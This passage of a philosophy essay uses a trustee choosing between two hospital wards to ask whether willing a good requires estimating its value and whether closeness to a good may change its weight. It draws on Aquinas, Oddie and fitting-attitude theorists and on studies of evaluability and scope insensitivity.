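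Kieran Setiya objects that the thesis is unnecessary. To act intentionally, people must know the reason that *explains* what they do. An explanatory reason can be a bad one, so it seems that a person could act on a reason while knowing that it is bad. Tenenbaum replies that it matters whose point of view we take. I can say that someone else believes a falsehood, but I can't easily believe something while regarding it as false. Likewise, I can explain your action by a reason I think worthless, but it is less clear that I could decide to act on such a reason myself. This reply shows that Setiya needs a further argument, but it doesn't show that the despairing man is impossible.

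The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that calling a thing good takes "an extra step" beyond wanting it. Orsi, in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, finds several arguments in this remark. To think that something is good is to suppose, however vaguely, that other people could recognise it as good too, and we often want things without supposing this. If we mean only that it is good for *us*, we are thinking about our long-term interests, which an immediate want needn't involve either. Williams also imagines someone who places all the value in their life in satisfying one desire. This person could surely want other things, but if wanting a thing meant valuing it, they would value those things too.

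A supporter of the appearance version can answer that the other things merely look good to this person, who judges that only one desire is worth satisfying. Orsi replies that if looking good is a kind of evaluation, the person faces a conflict of values and doesn't find value in only one thing. This reply seems too quick, because someone who knows that two lines are equal but still sees one as longer does not have two opinions about their length. Orsi's doubts about immediate wants are more persuasive, though he accepts that a powerful enough theory of action could justify setting such examples aside.

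Together, these objections make it doubtful that whatever a person wills seems good to them. But the trustee's problem doesn't depend on that claim, because she is trying to act for the sake of what is good, not acting out of despair or on a whim. A person who funds a ward *because* it is the better project must think it is better, just as a person who takes an umbrella because it is raining must think it is raining. This narrower claim holds even if Velleman and Williams are right about people who aren't acting for the sake of what is good.

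Someone can judge one option better and still choose another. In one of Tenenbaum's examples, a student who thinks it would be better to revise for an exam watches a whole season of a television series. Donald Davidson explained such cases by distinguishing two judgements. The student judges that revising is best *given all the considerations*, but irrationally acts on the unqualified judgement that watching is best. Whether or not Davidson's explanation is right, the trustee could likewise conclude that the distant ward is better and still send the money to the nearby one.

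### Equal weight for every good

If the trustee tries to avoid estimating by giving every good the same weight, she still has to decide what counts as *one* good. If each ward's relief is one good, the wards are tied. If each patient's relief is one good, the distant ward wins by 60 to 40. If each hour of relief is one good, and the nearby patients would each get three hours a day while the distant patients would each get one, the nearby ward wins by 120 to 60.

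She has been told to weight goods equally, but she still has to decide which unit to use. In the original example she would probably count patients, because they are all in equal pain and relieving any one of them seems worth about as much as relieving any other. That is an estimate of value, and John Taurek, who denied that numbers should decide such cases, might accept it without agreeing that the values of relieving each patient add up.

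Suppose the 40 nearby patients are in agony and the 60 distant ones have mild headaches. If the trustee keeps counting patients equally, she will pay to treat the headaches. If she refuses, she is judging that relief from agony is worth more. She can leave out the estimate only by giving up her aim of preferring the greater good. Impartiality means giving equal weight to *equal* goods, and she needs an estimate to know which goods are equal.

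### Drawing lots

If the trustee tossed a coin, nobody could accuse her of favouring her neighbours. With the original figures, the expected number of patients relieved by a fair toss is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 50. She could instead draw one name from all hundred patients and fund that patient's ward. The distant ward would then have a 60% chance of being funded, and the expected number would be 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52. Funding the distant ward outright would relieve 60 patients, ten more than expected from the toss and eight more than expected from the draw.

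She might think that giving everyone a chance is worth that loss, but then she is comparing the value of fairness with the value of relief. She also has to decide what goes into the draw. The money could buy a new carpet for the boardroom, and if she gave the carpet the same chance as each ward, the expected number of patients relieved would fall to about 33. She leaves it out because she thinks it is worth much less than pain relief. To avoid even that judgement, she would have to draw from everything the money could buy, and the patients would almost certainly get nothing.

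Drawing lots makes sense when two options are equally good, or when nobody can tell which is better. A trustee with one bed and two patients in equal need could reasonably draw a name, but she first has to judge that their needs are equal.

### Deferring to a better judge

People defer to others all the time, as Elga does to his weather forecaster, and often they should. If a colleague has visited both wards, the trustee can use his patient counts instead of her own. She can check his reliability by comparing his past counts with hospital records.

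It is harder for her to defer to him about value. Suppose one project would relieve more pain and another would give patients longer lives, and the colleague says the longer lives are worth more. She can't check his past answers against records, because there are no records of how much a year of life is really worth. She can ask whether he is well informed, whether he noticed things she had missed, and whether his earlier judgements seem sensible now. This may give her good grounds for trusting him more than herself, but she would be using her own sense of what matters to choose whose sense of what matters to follow.

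If the trustee picked an adviser without any such judgement, perhaps by taking the first name in the telephone directory, she would be drawing lots again, this time among advisers. Even if she chose well, she would only be passing the estimate to somebody else. The colleague has to estimate the projects himself or find another adviser, and if he and the trustee each waited for the other's opinion, neither ward would get the money.

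The trustee may lose something by deferring even when her colleague is right. Orsi discusses Aquinas's claim that a good will must will the good for the sake of the good. He takes this to mean that a person's will is out of order if she wants something good without seeing how good it is. A trustee who funds the better project only because her colleague told her to has directed the money well without appreciating what makes the project better. This might not matter to the patients. She could reduce the loss by asking her colleague for his reasons, and she might then come to share his estimate.

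### Willing whatever is in fact best

The trustee could will that the money go to whichever project is in fact better, rather than to a particular ward. She could leave the charity's bank a standing order to "pay the better project." The order contains no ranking and gives no weight to her opinions. If she discovers that her figures were wrong, she doesn't have to change it.

This comes closer to leaving the estimate out than equal weight, drawing lots or deference does, because what she wills doesn't include it. But the bank can't carry out the order until someone names a ward, and to do that they have to judge which ward is better. Suppose the trustee had an odd disposition that always led her to the better project, although she didn't know which one it was or why she was choosing it. The right patients would get relief, but on Boswell's account she would not be choosing the project for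 the reason that it was better. The good would guide her only in the blind way that he contrasts with acting for a reason.

Michael Smith has a different worry about such a will. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he separates two ways of wanting to do what is right. A person who wants it *de re* (of the thing) wants to do particular things that are right, such as helping a friend or telling the truth when these are right. A person who wants it *de dicto* (as described) wants to do what is right as such, whatever that turns out to be. Smith thinks that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the welfare of their families, friends and others. To care only about doing what is right, and about everything else as a means to that, is in his view a fetish and not a virtue.

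Smith uses the charge of fetishism to argue about how moral judgements motivate people. Suppose you mean to vote for one party, and a friend convinces you that it would be right to vote for another. If you are a good and strong-willed person, you will normally become motivated to vote the other way. Smith explains this by saying that a moral judgement motivates anyone who is practically rational. Externalists, his opponents, think it motivates people only if they also have a suitable desire. Smith argues that externalists can explain the reliable change in your motivation only by attributing to you a standing desire to do whatever is right, which he says would make the good person a fetishist.

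The same complaint can be made about the trustee's standing order, even though it is about what is best rather than what is right. If she wants to relieve the 60 patients only because their relief fits the description "the better project", she doesn't seem to care about the patients themselves.

Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, in *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999), defended externalism against Smith. She argued that a desire to be moral need not reduce everything else to a means, and that it can lead a person to develop new concerns that no longer depend on it. The trustee might read about the distant ward only out of conscientiousness and end up caring about the patients for their own sake. Vanessa Carbonell, in *De dicto desires and morality as fetish* (2013), pointed out that one prominent account of the morally best people gives them exactly the desire that Smith condemns. Since it would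 be strange if the best people all had a fetish, Carbonell concluded that the desire needn't be one.

Ron Aboodi went further in *One Thought Too Few* (2017), arguing that people sometimes need this desire, as when they have good reason to be unsure of their basic values and it matters morally that they resolve the doubt. The trustee, for example, might care directly about both relieving pain and extending lives without knowing which matters more. These concerns would motivate her to pursue each goal, but neither would give her much motive to find out whether she has their relative importance right. A desire to do what is really best would. She would still have to act before she was certain, which raises separate questions about moral doubt.

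Smith's charge therefore seems fair against a trustee who cares only about doing whatever is best, but not against one who also cares about other things. If she cares about the patients directly, she will want to relieve them without consulting the standing order. Her concern to do what is best will also make her willing to change her plans when she finds that another ward needs the money more.

### The route to the good

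Even if willing a good must involve an estimate of its value, it doesn't follow that people only ever will their own estimates. Suppose the trustee funds the distant ward and later learns that it never opened. If she had willed only that the money go to the ward she *rated* highest, she would have got what she wanted and could be content. But she would be dismayed, because she wanted the patients to be out of pain.

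Aquinas's account of ends and means helps to explain this. In his example, someone wills to be healthy and then, after considering how to get well, wills to engage a physician. He says that what the will wants in a means is the end. The trustee's judgement about the distant ward leads her from wanting relief to wanting to fund that ward, much as the patient's judgement about physicians leads from wanting health to wanting to engage one. Without such a judgement she could not get from her general wish to a particular ward, but she doesn't want the money to go wherever her judgement directs it regardless of whether that judgement is right.

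Showing that the trustee's own interests get no extra weight is harder, because Aquinas held that a good does not move the will unless it also appears *suitable* to the person. That sounds rather like Anselm's remark that nobody wills anything unless they think it benefits them. But Orsi interprets suitability as what connects a general judgement of value with the particular person who has to act on it. Someone can agree that sons should honour their parents but remain unmoved until it seems suitable to them that sons do so. On this interpretation, relieving 60 strangers could seem suitable to the trustee even if she gained nothing by it. Aquinas also believed that everyone ultimately desires their own perfection, so a person who accepts his whole theory will find it harder to keep self-interest out, but the numbered argument does not use that claim.

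If Williams is right about what "good" means, the requirement that a thing seem good may even discourage partiality. A trustee who thinks of relief in the nearby ward as *good*, and not merely as something she wants, supposes that other people could recognise it as good too. This makes favouring oneself awkward for defenders of the guise of the good. Hazlett (2018), in *The guise of the good and the problem of partiality*, proposes that such partial attitudes are a kind of illusion. The trustee needs some estimate of what her mother's relief is worth to compare the wards, but Aquinas's argument doesn't require her to count it as 22 when she counts everyone else's as 1.

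## Whether closeness to a good may change its weight

Many people would think something was wrong with a daughter who gave her mother's relief no more weight than anyone else's. Most of us would find parents cold if they cared no more about their own child's pain than about a stranger's.

This is a problem for the fitting-attitude account, on which the better of two things is the one it is fitting to prefer. If that means fitting for everyone, then people who respond fittingly must all have the same preferences. Köglsperger (2026), in *Fitting Blame and the Partiality Problem*, sets out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

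- Two things can be equally valuable.
- Two things are equally valuable if and only if it is fitting for everyone to value them equally.
- It is sometimes fitting for a particular person to value two equally valuable things unequally, because of a personal relationship.

According to Olson's *Fitting Attitude Analyses of Value and the Partiality Challenge* (2009), A. C. Ewing was one of the first philosophers to notice the problem. Brand Blanshard pressed it against Ewing's own account in 1961. People who feel more distress at their own child's suffering than at a stranger's don't usually think the stranger's suffering is less bad. As Blanshard put it, "the judged badness may be the same while the fitting attitudes differ".

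Some people would go further and say it is fitting to prefer saving your own child's life to saving two strangers. *moral theories and fittingness* (2015), a post on a philosophy blog, points out that consequentialists have to answer this claim too. The preferred outcome here is the worse one, as it is when a trustee prefers to fund the nearby ward.

### Erin's egrets and Tammy's takahe

Graham Oddie gives an example that doesn't involve family. Erin grew up beside some wetlands, where she spent her spare time studying and drawing the egrets. She now works for a hedge fund, which turns out to control a project to build houses and a supermarket on the wetlands. She resigns, takes badly paid part-time work and starts a campaign to save them. Ten thousand miles away, Tammy loves the takahe, a New Zealand bird that people believed extinct until a sighting in 1948. She has no gift for fieldwork,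 so she works harder at her job in real estate and gives the extra money to a foundation that protects the birds.

Erin then hears about the takahe. The hedge fund would take her back, and she could abandon the wetlands and send her salary to Tammy's foundation. Egrets have plenty of habitat elsewhere and takahe are very rare, so suppose that saving the takahe's habitat would do more good. Erin still doesn't want to switch. Oddie finds it close to absurd to say she is responding wrongly. If the two habitats were equal in value, the account would still tell her to be indifferent between them, and a tiny improvement to the takahe project would then oblige her to abandon the wetlands.

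Some philosophers think that when two goods are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal, a person may prefer either one. This doesn't help Erin, because the takahe project is better.

### Looking larger from nearby

Oddie suggests that to desire something is for it to appear good, and how things appear depends on where you are. If Dom and Eric stand beside two boxes of the same size, each sees the nearer box as larger, though nothing is wrong with their eyes. Oddie thinks that states of affairs can likewise be near to a person or far away in "value space", and that the near ones should count for more in the person's desires. Suppose your daughter and a stranger are in equally bad pain, and there is only one dose of morphine. Oddie thinks it is fitting to prefer that your daughter gets it. It would not be fitting to believe that her pain is worse, or to care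 nothing about the stranger's. Chappell (2007), reviewing Oddie's book *Value, Reality and Desire*, calls the idea rich and promising because it lets value be the same for everyone while desires differ.

Oddie also thinks that closeness can outweigh small differences in value. He argues that it would be strange if closeness could decide between two equal goods but counted for nothing once one of them was slightly better. But tie-breakers often work like that. A chess club might toss a coin to decide a tied match without thinking that a coin toss should ever override a half-point lead. Oddie needs closeness to make a good look larger, say by 10%, so that it decides between equals and also outweighs any advantage smaller than 10%.

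It is hard to say how much closeness should magnify a good. If we measure the distance to a box, we can calculate how large it should look, but Oddie admits that distance in value is somewhat metaphorical. The trustee would prefer the nearby ward only if her mother's relief looked more than 21 times its real size, and Oddie's account gives her no way to tell whether that is a proper effect of closeness or a gross distortion.

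Acting on such desires raises a further difficulty. Suppose you need the larger of two boxes to pack a lamp. The nearer box may take up more of your view, but it would be foolish to choose it for that reason. You would allow for the distance, or measure the boxes. Vision already corrects for distance to some extent. Milona and Schroeder, in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, note that when two things cast images of the same size on the retina and one seems farther away, we see that one as larger.

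So if desires are like sight, the trustee makes no mistake when her mother's pain looms large, but she should still allow for closeness before she decides where the money goes. Oddie goes further. He says that if it is fitting for Erin to prefer the wetlands, it is also fitting for her to be more motivated to save them, and nobody can then fittingly criticise her for doing so. The comparison with sight doesn't support that conclusion, because nobody recommends acting on how big things look without correcting for distance.

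Being near something sometimes matters in itself. A small umbrella over your head keeps you drier than a marquee across the field, but this has nothing to do with how large the umbrella looks. Erin's defenders might do better to argue that her history with the wetlands actually changes the value of what she can do there.

### Saving the wetlands oneself

Oddie makes roughly this argument in another proposal. Philosophers usually take value to belong to states of affairs, such as the wetlands' survival. Oddie suggests that it belongs to properties, which include the ways a person can be. If two skiers both want to win Olympic gold, in a sense they want the same thing, the property of winning, though only one of them can have it. Some properties belong to everyone or to no one, such as living in a world where the wetlands survive. But only a few people could have the property of saving wetlands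 they have known since childhood.

Oddie combines this with the view that a thing is valuable in proportion to its richness, roughly how much complexity it unites into a whole. Playing Bach's Goldberg Variations well is richer than paying someone else to play them. Similarly, saving the wetlands herself could be richer for Erin than paying for the takahe's protection. She can then agree that the takahe's survival is the better state of affairs and still fittingly prefer her own project. Tammy doesn't have to disagree, since she has no history with the wetlands and could not have the property that Erin would have in saving them. Oddie accepts that if the takahe's habitat were rich enough, its value would far outweigh whatever Erin's connection adds.

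This defends Erin without relying on distance, and everyone can share a single ranking of properties, but one person can have fitting preferences that conflict. Oddie imagines an asteroid that will destroy one of two inhabited planets, yours or a slightly richer twin. It would be better for the twin to survive if you judge by the properties that everyone shares, but surviving with your family is far better than becoming rubble if you judge by the properties you would have yourself. Oddie says it doesn't seem totally irrational to accept a tiny loss to the universe for such a large gain. He may be right, but the trustee's loss is not tiny, and she would need a way to compare the two kinds of value.

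This account also seems an odd explanation of why people are devoted to each other. The trustee wants her mother to be out of pain. If much of the value lay in *being the daughter who relieved her*, the trustee should feel somewhat disappointed when another charity gets there first, but most daughters would simply be glad. By implying that people should prefer the richer properties for themselves, the account also comes close to measuring goods by how they affect the valuer, which is the habit the trustee has been trying to break.

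### Are partial desires illusions?

Suppose a hundred people each buy a raffle ticket, and each wants to win. No result is absolutely better than any other. If wanting to win means seeing one's own win as better than anyone else's, then all hundred people see a difference that isn't there. After criticising three other solutions, Hazlett accepts this sort of conclusion and treats partial attitudes, including people's special concern for themselves, as illusions.

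A person can have an illusion without believing it, so a ticket holder can know that her winning would be no better than someone else's and still want to win. Hazlett and Oddie can therefore both accept that the trustee may want her mother's relief more than a stranger's without thinking that it is worth more. They disagree about whether her mother's relief appearing better is accurate for someone in her position. If that appearance is an illusion, she has a good reason not to act on it.

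One could avoid the illusion by saying that each ticket holder sees winning as good *for her*, so all hundred are right. But Milona and Schroeder point out that people also want things that do nothing for them. Kunal, in their example, wants a friend of a friend to get a promotion. The promotion wouldn't benefit Kunal, so on this view he would be under an illusion. One could then say that selfish desires present things as good for oneself and unselfish ones present things as good absolutely. Milona and Schroeder reply with the case of Jasmine and Jacqueline, who belong to different families in the same tribe. When food runs short, each wants her own family to eat rather than the other's. Neither desire is selfish, but it can't be absolutely better for each family to eat instead of the other.

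Milona and Schroeder also doubt that these desires could be illusions. It would be silly to claim that people's experiences of squares represent triangles, since everyone's experience would then be wrong nearly all the time. They conclude that we should attribute a content to a kind of perception only if healthy people's perceptions of that kind are accurate, or go wrong in the way that illusions do. Illusions come from habits that normally work. A ventriloquist can fool us because voices usually do come from moving mouths. But an Olympic runner who wants to win is responding to thoughts of her own glory, status and future endorsements, and these are not normally signs that her victory would be better for the world. If her desire presents winning as absolutely good, it comes from a systematically mistaken habit.

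A defender of Hazlett could reply that closeness is often a decent guide to where one can do the most good. People usually know more about those close to them and can help them sooner, so putting their needs first might work well most of the time and mislead only in unusual cases like the trustee's. This is plausible for a mother's pain, but it doesn't explain the runner's case.

Milona and Schroeder think that desires present *reasons*. If you want a coke and believe there is one in the fridge, you see yourself as having a reason to go to the fridge. Each runner sees reasons to train hard and eat well, and all of them are right. Milona and Schroeder compare this with the common view that you shouldn't kill one innocent person even to prevent two other killings. This view is puzzling if only the badness of the outcome counts, but not if each person has a reason not to kill. Similarly, the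 trustee's desire could show her a real reason to fund the nearby ward even though the distant one would do more good.

Whether she has such a reason is a separate question. In the case of the two families, Milona and Schroeder assume that when survival is at stake, people normally have reason to favour those with whom they have the closest bonds. Most people would agree, but Sidgwick's followers would ask for an impartial justification, and the trustee can't answer them with an argument that already assumes people have this reason.

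### Better relative to whom?

In the early 1980s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed that how good an outcome is can depend on who is evaluating it, an idea he called evaluator relativity. Relief for the 40 might be better relative to the trustee, and relief for the 60 better relative to a stranger. This wouldn't mean that relief for the 40 was better *for* the trustee, or that she merely believed it was better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consequentialists use relative value to make room for special obligations. They can say that parents should bring about the outcome that is best relative to *them*, which may be one in which their own children do well.

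Donald Regan argued against Sen's proposal in 1983, and many critics, including Mark Schroeder and Michael Zimmerman, still doubt that the idea is intelligible. The idea would also be of little use to the charity's board. If two trustees each call their own mother's ward better, and each means "better relative to me", they are not disagreeing, and the board cannot decide which of them is right.

Supporters answer the critics by defining an outcome as better relative to a person if that person has reason to prefer it. Relative value is then clear enough, but it can no longer justify anything. The trustee can't defend her preference for the nearby ward by saying it is better relative to her if that only means she has reason to prefer it.

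### Who must find it fitting?

Olson denies that partial preferences are fitting. On his view, as Köglsperger describes it, people morally ought to give more weight to the troubles of those close to them, but this doesn't show that those troubles *merit* more concern. He compares this to cases where people have reason to value something that doesn't merit it, as when a demon threatens to harm them if they don't. If he is right, the trustee may have a duty to care more about her mother even though every patient's relief merits equal concern.

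Köglsperger replies that relationships and demons affect us differently. You can't come to admire a demon just by learning that he will otherwise kill your family. You would have to work at it, perhaps by dwelling on his better features or taking a drug. Concern for a friend comes directly, and it doesn't seem to be a useful mistake. This makes Olson's comparison less convincing, although a feeling can come directly and still be out of proportion.

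McHugh and Way's *Value and Idiosyncratic Fitting Attitudes* (2021) offers a way to accept partial preferences as fitting without letting them determine what is better. Howard's *Getting Attitudes Right* illustrates this with Sam, who would rather see his friend Sarah escape from trouble than a stranger, Steven. The preference is fitting for Sam but not for everyone, so McHugh and Way call it idiosyncratically fitting. A neutral agent is someone for whom no preference between the two escapes is idiosyncratically fitting, and the better escape is the one it is fitting for a neutral agent to prefer. The trustee isn't neutral between the wards, so her preference for the nearby ward can be fitting without making that ward the better one.

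Howard objects by imagining a world that contains only Sam, Sarah and Steven, where everyone is Sarah's friend, including Sarah herself. It is fitting for everyone in this world to prefer her escape, so the preference isn't idiosyncratic and Sam counts as neutral. Sarah's escape therefore counts as better than Steven's, although nothing about either escape has changed. McHugh and Way could reply that the preference would not be fitting for everyone who *might* have existed. But Howard seems right that a bias doesn't disappear when everyone shares it. Whether Sam is impartial should depend on what he is responding to. Howard quotes Bernard Williams's principle that "it's me" can never in itself be a moral reason. The trustee applies much the same test when she rewrites her reason without mentioning herself.

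*Fitting Attitudes and Solitary Goods* (2013) suggests correcting for distance with a veil of ignorance. The trustee could suppose that she doesn't know which of the hundred patients is her mother. Even if she still counts her mother as 22, there is a 60% chance that the extra 21 belongs to the distant ward. That ward scores 60 + 0.6 × 21 = 72.6 and the nearby one scores 40 + 0.4 × 21 = 48.4, so she can reach the impartial answer without loving her mother any less.

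### A different feeling

Köglsperger's own subject is blame. In her example, a stranger called Steve makes discriminatory remarks about Anne's husband, Bert. Anne also hears that another man treated someone she doesn't know in exactly the same way. She is much angrier with Steve, and this seems fitting, even though she judges the two men equally at fault.

Köglsperger explains this by distinguishing two kinds of anger. Anyone can feel indignation on behalf of another person, and from a neutral point of view both men merit it equally. Resentment is personal and depends on people's relationships to each other. Anne can fittingly resent Steve because he wronged her husband, without claiming that he is more blameworthy from everyone's point of view.

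The trustee could say something similar about her mother. She dreads the phone ringing at night, and nobody expects her to feel that dread for 60 strangers. Her closeness to her mother can give her feelings that others need not share, without making her mother's relief a greater good. This seems truer to how people care about their families than the idea that they feel the same thing for family and strangers in different amounts. But the money can go to only one ward, and the trustee still has to decide how far her feelings should influence the choice. Köglsperger leaves the corresponding question about blame open.

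### The judge and the thief's wife

In *The Goodness and Badness of the Interior Act of Willing*, another question in the *Summa*, Aquinas asks whether people must always will the same things as God. He gives the example of a judge who wills that a thief be put to death, because the execution is just. The thief's wife wills that he live, because being killed is bad by nature. Aquinas says both wills are good, since the judge is responsible for the common good, while the wife has to consider the good of her family. Similarly, if God wills that a man die, the man's son doesn't have to will it too.

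Oddie would say that the thief's life seems to matter more to his wife because she is closer to him. Aquinas explains the disagreement between the wife and the judge by what each is considering. The thief's death is good under one description and bad under another, so the wife could agree with everything the judge says about justice and still want her husband to live.

But Aquinas adds that a person wills a particular good rightly only if they refer it to the common good as its end. In his terms, the wife should will her husband's life *materially*, as the thing she wants, and the common good *formally*, as what ultimately makes a thing worth wanting. Presumably she could then plead with the judge but not bribe him.

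The trustee is in both the wife's position and the judge's. As a daughter, she can hope that the nearby ward gets the money and be sad if it doesn't, but as a trustee she is responsible for all hundred patients and should count them equally. The wife's wish isn't wrong, but nobody would ask her to judge her husband's case. If the trustee can't give her mother the same weight as any other patient when the board votes, she should leave the vote to her colleagues.

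Erin has no such office, and she is spending her own working life on the wetlands. Aquinas's condition would require her to want them saved as part of a wider good. That would rule out sabotaging the takahe project but wouldn't obviously require her to return to the hedge fund. Paytas would ask her for an impartial justification, and her lifelong knowledge of the egrets might provide one. Parfit and Crisp could let her appeal to the attachment itself.

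## Finding and correcting errors in one's estimates

A trustee who counts her mother as one patient among many can still misjudge the two wards. If she were as likely to guess too high as too low, she could do little except look for more information. But some errors tend in one direction, and a person who knows the direction can allow for them before choosing.

### Judging one good at a time

Suppose each ward also has patients whom the treatment can't help. On Monday the trustee reads that the money would relieve 40 of the nearby ward's 42 patients, and on Friday she reads that it would relieve 60 of the distant ward's 120. The nearby project sounds much better because it would relieve nearly all the ward's patients rather than half, but the distant one would relieve 20 more people.

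Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, got people to make this kind of mistake about ice cream. He asked 69 students to imagine that they were on a beach in Chicago and wanted some. One group saw a drawing of 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, another saw 7 ounces piled above the rim of a 5-ounce cup, and a third group saw both. All of them wrote down the most they would pay. In another study, 104 students did the same for dinnerware in a clearance sale. The larger set contained everything in the smaller one and seven more intact pieces, but it also had nine broken ones. On average, the students offered these prices:

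| | Judged alone | Judged side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 8 oz of ice cream in a 10 oz cup | $1.66 | $1.85 |
| 7 oz of ice cream in a 5 oz cup | $2.26 | $1.56 |
| Dinnerware, 31 intact pieces and 9 broken | $23.25 | $32.03 |
| Dinnerware, 24 intact pieces | $32.69 | $29.70 |

Students who saw only one option offered more for the smaller amount, but students who saw both offered more for the larger. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews other reversals of this kind.

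One explanation comes from Hsee (1996), who had already proposed in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* that people who judge a thing alone rely on the features they know how to judge, even if other features matter more. Most people don't know whether 8 ounces is a lot of ice cream, but they can see that a cup isn't full. Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would pay a programmer who had to use a language called KY. One candidate had written 10 KY programs and had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5, and the other had written 70 programs and had an average of 3.0. Students who saw only one candidate offered more to the one with better grades, while students who saw both leaned towards the one with more experience. When Hsee asked how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, on a scale from 1 to 4, grades scored 3.7 and experience 2.1.

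So people overestimate a good that compares well with its own surroundings and underestimate one that compares badly. Hsee thought that people in the ice cream business would probably not be fooled, because they know what a given amount is worth. Likewise, a trustee who knew how many patients a grant of this size usually relieves could read one brochure at a time without much danger. A trustee who doesn't know this could put the two numbers, 40 and 60, side by side and cross out the sizes of the wards.

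Seeing options side by side may correct people's estimates less than Hsee's studies suggested. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations*, repeated three of those studies with 403 people. Those who judged one option alone again favoured the lesser one, though for ice cream the effect was less than half its original size. But people who saw both options showed a much weaker preference for the larger one than Hsee had found, and for the dinnerware Vonasch and colleagues could not rule out that there was no preference at all. A conference talk on the replication, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), raised the possibility that Hsee's explanation is wrong. The dinnerware result may have a more ordinary explanation, since somebody has to throw away the nine broken pieces, but that would not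 explain the ice cream result.

An experiment with real money gives better support for the remedy. In *True Context-dependent Preferences*, Mazar, Koszegi and Ariely (2013) offered 60 students the chance to buy a travel mug at a price drawn at random from one of two lists, chosen by a coin toss. The low list gave a 50% chance of $1 and the high list a 50% chance of $10, with the remaining chance spread evenly over the prices in between. Each student named a maximum price and got the mug only if the drawn price was no higher, so it was in their interest to name the most they would really pay. Although the coin toss gave no information about the mug, students who named a price after the toss offered $2.42 on average under the low list and $5.08 under the high one. Students who had to name a price for both lists before the toss offered $3.09 and $3.44, a difference small enough to be due to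 chance.

Naming both prices made the students more consistent, but Mazar and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't show which prices were closer to what the mug was worth to each student. Side-by-side comparison can also cause errors. *Misprediction of affective outcomes* describes Hsee and Zhang's 2004 argument that people who compare two options directly tend to overpredict how much happier the larger one will make them. Whoever ends up with an option usually has nothing to compare it with. Hsee makes the same point about a critic who reads two versions of a novel and recommends the better one, although readers, who will see only one version, might have enjoyed the other more.

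This doesn't matter much for the trustee's main question, because relief for 60 is worth the same whether or not anybody compares it with relief for 40. It would matter if she were choosing between two kinds of bed, because one mattress might look far better beside the other even though a patient who slept on either would never notice the difference. She should compare the options to find out which has more of something, and then consider each alone to find out whether the extra would make any difference to the people who get it.

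### Losing sight of scale

People may respond very little to numbers, even when they have the right ones. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Exxon paid for research into contingent valuation, a method that asks people what they would pay for things nobody sells, such as clean lakes. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, collected 1,205 questionnaires from shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The questionnaire asked what they would pay for wire nets to keep migrating waterfowl out of ponds of waste oil, which kill them. The nets would save 2,000 birds in one version, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in a third. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by a tenth. The median offer was $25 in all three versions.

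There are several reasons not to read these figures as measures of how good people thought each outcome was. On that reading, saving 2,000 birds would be about nine-tenths as good as saving 200,000. Desvousges and colleagues left out 29% of the answers because people had protested, given no number or named an extreme sum. The questionnaire also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so someone who paid attention to the percentages would have seen little difference between them.

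In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) defends these surveys. He designs such surveys himself, so he too had a stake in the answer. When he removed the highest and lowest offers from the bird data, people offered significantly more when the nets would save a larger percentage of the birds, although the offers still didn't rise at every step. Schkade and Payne had given the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. The average offers, from the fewest birds to the most, were $84, $62 and $122. Carson showed that without the two largest offers, the averages are $54, $62 and $88, which at least rise with the number of birds. He also listed more than 30 studies, on subjects from drinking water to sea turtles, in which separate groups of people offered significantly more for more of a good.

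This is strong evidence that people are not completely blind to scale, but it doesn't show that they respond to it enough. Someone who would pay $30 to save 2,000 birds and $31 to save 200,000 does offer more for the larger number, but only $1 more for 100 times as many birds. In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three studies that allowed them to judge whether the response was large enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that Desvousges et al. had misinterpreted one of the studies they criticised.

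A weak response to size can also be reasonable. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, list 13 explanations for it. One is that extra amounts of a good may be worth less and less. In a study of panda habitat that they describe, people would pay 72 cents a hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for an extra hectare once there were 200. People may also doubt that anyone will carry out a very large plan. Carson mentions a survey in which people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve three-quarters of them, probably because they found the full plan implausible. Lopes and Kipperberg asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in the Arctic. The average was 1,086 kroner for a small spill and 1,869 for a very large one, the only statistically significant difference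 between sizes. The response to size became clearer when they accounted for how likely people thought the plan was to work.

How much people would pay therefore depends on their budgets and doubts as well as on how good they think the outcome is. The trustee shouldn't treat the amount she would give of her own money as an estimate of a project's value.

Her feelings may be an even worse guide. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) concluded in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* that people who value things by feeling respond strongly to the difference between nothing and something but hardly at all to further increases, while people who calculate respond more steadily. The evidence is still thin. FORRT's atlas of replications, in its entry *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, lists one attempt to repeat the work, with a mixed result.

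If they are right, the error favours small goods over large ones. One photograph of a patient in pain might move the trustee almost as much as a report on 60. To correct for this, she could ask how good it would be to relieve one patient, and then how much the value should grow as the number rises to 40 and 60. If she values relief for 60 only slightly more than relief for 40, she needs a reason. Extra land for pandas can add little value because at some point they have all they can use, but that reason doesn't apply to the patients, since the sixtieth is in as much pain as the first.

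### The best-looking option

Suppose the trustee has ten projects to choose from, and each would in fact relieve 50 patients. Her estimates are honest and right on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall between 40 and 60. If she picks the project with the highest estimate, that estimate will average about 65, but the project will relieve only 50 patients. With three projects, the highest estimate would average about 58.

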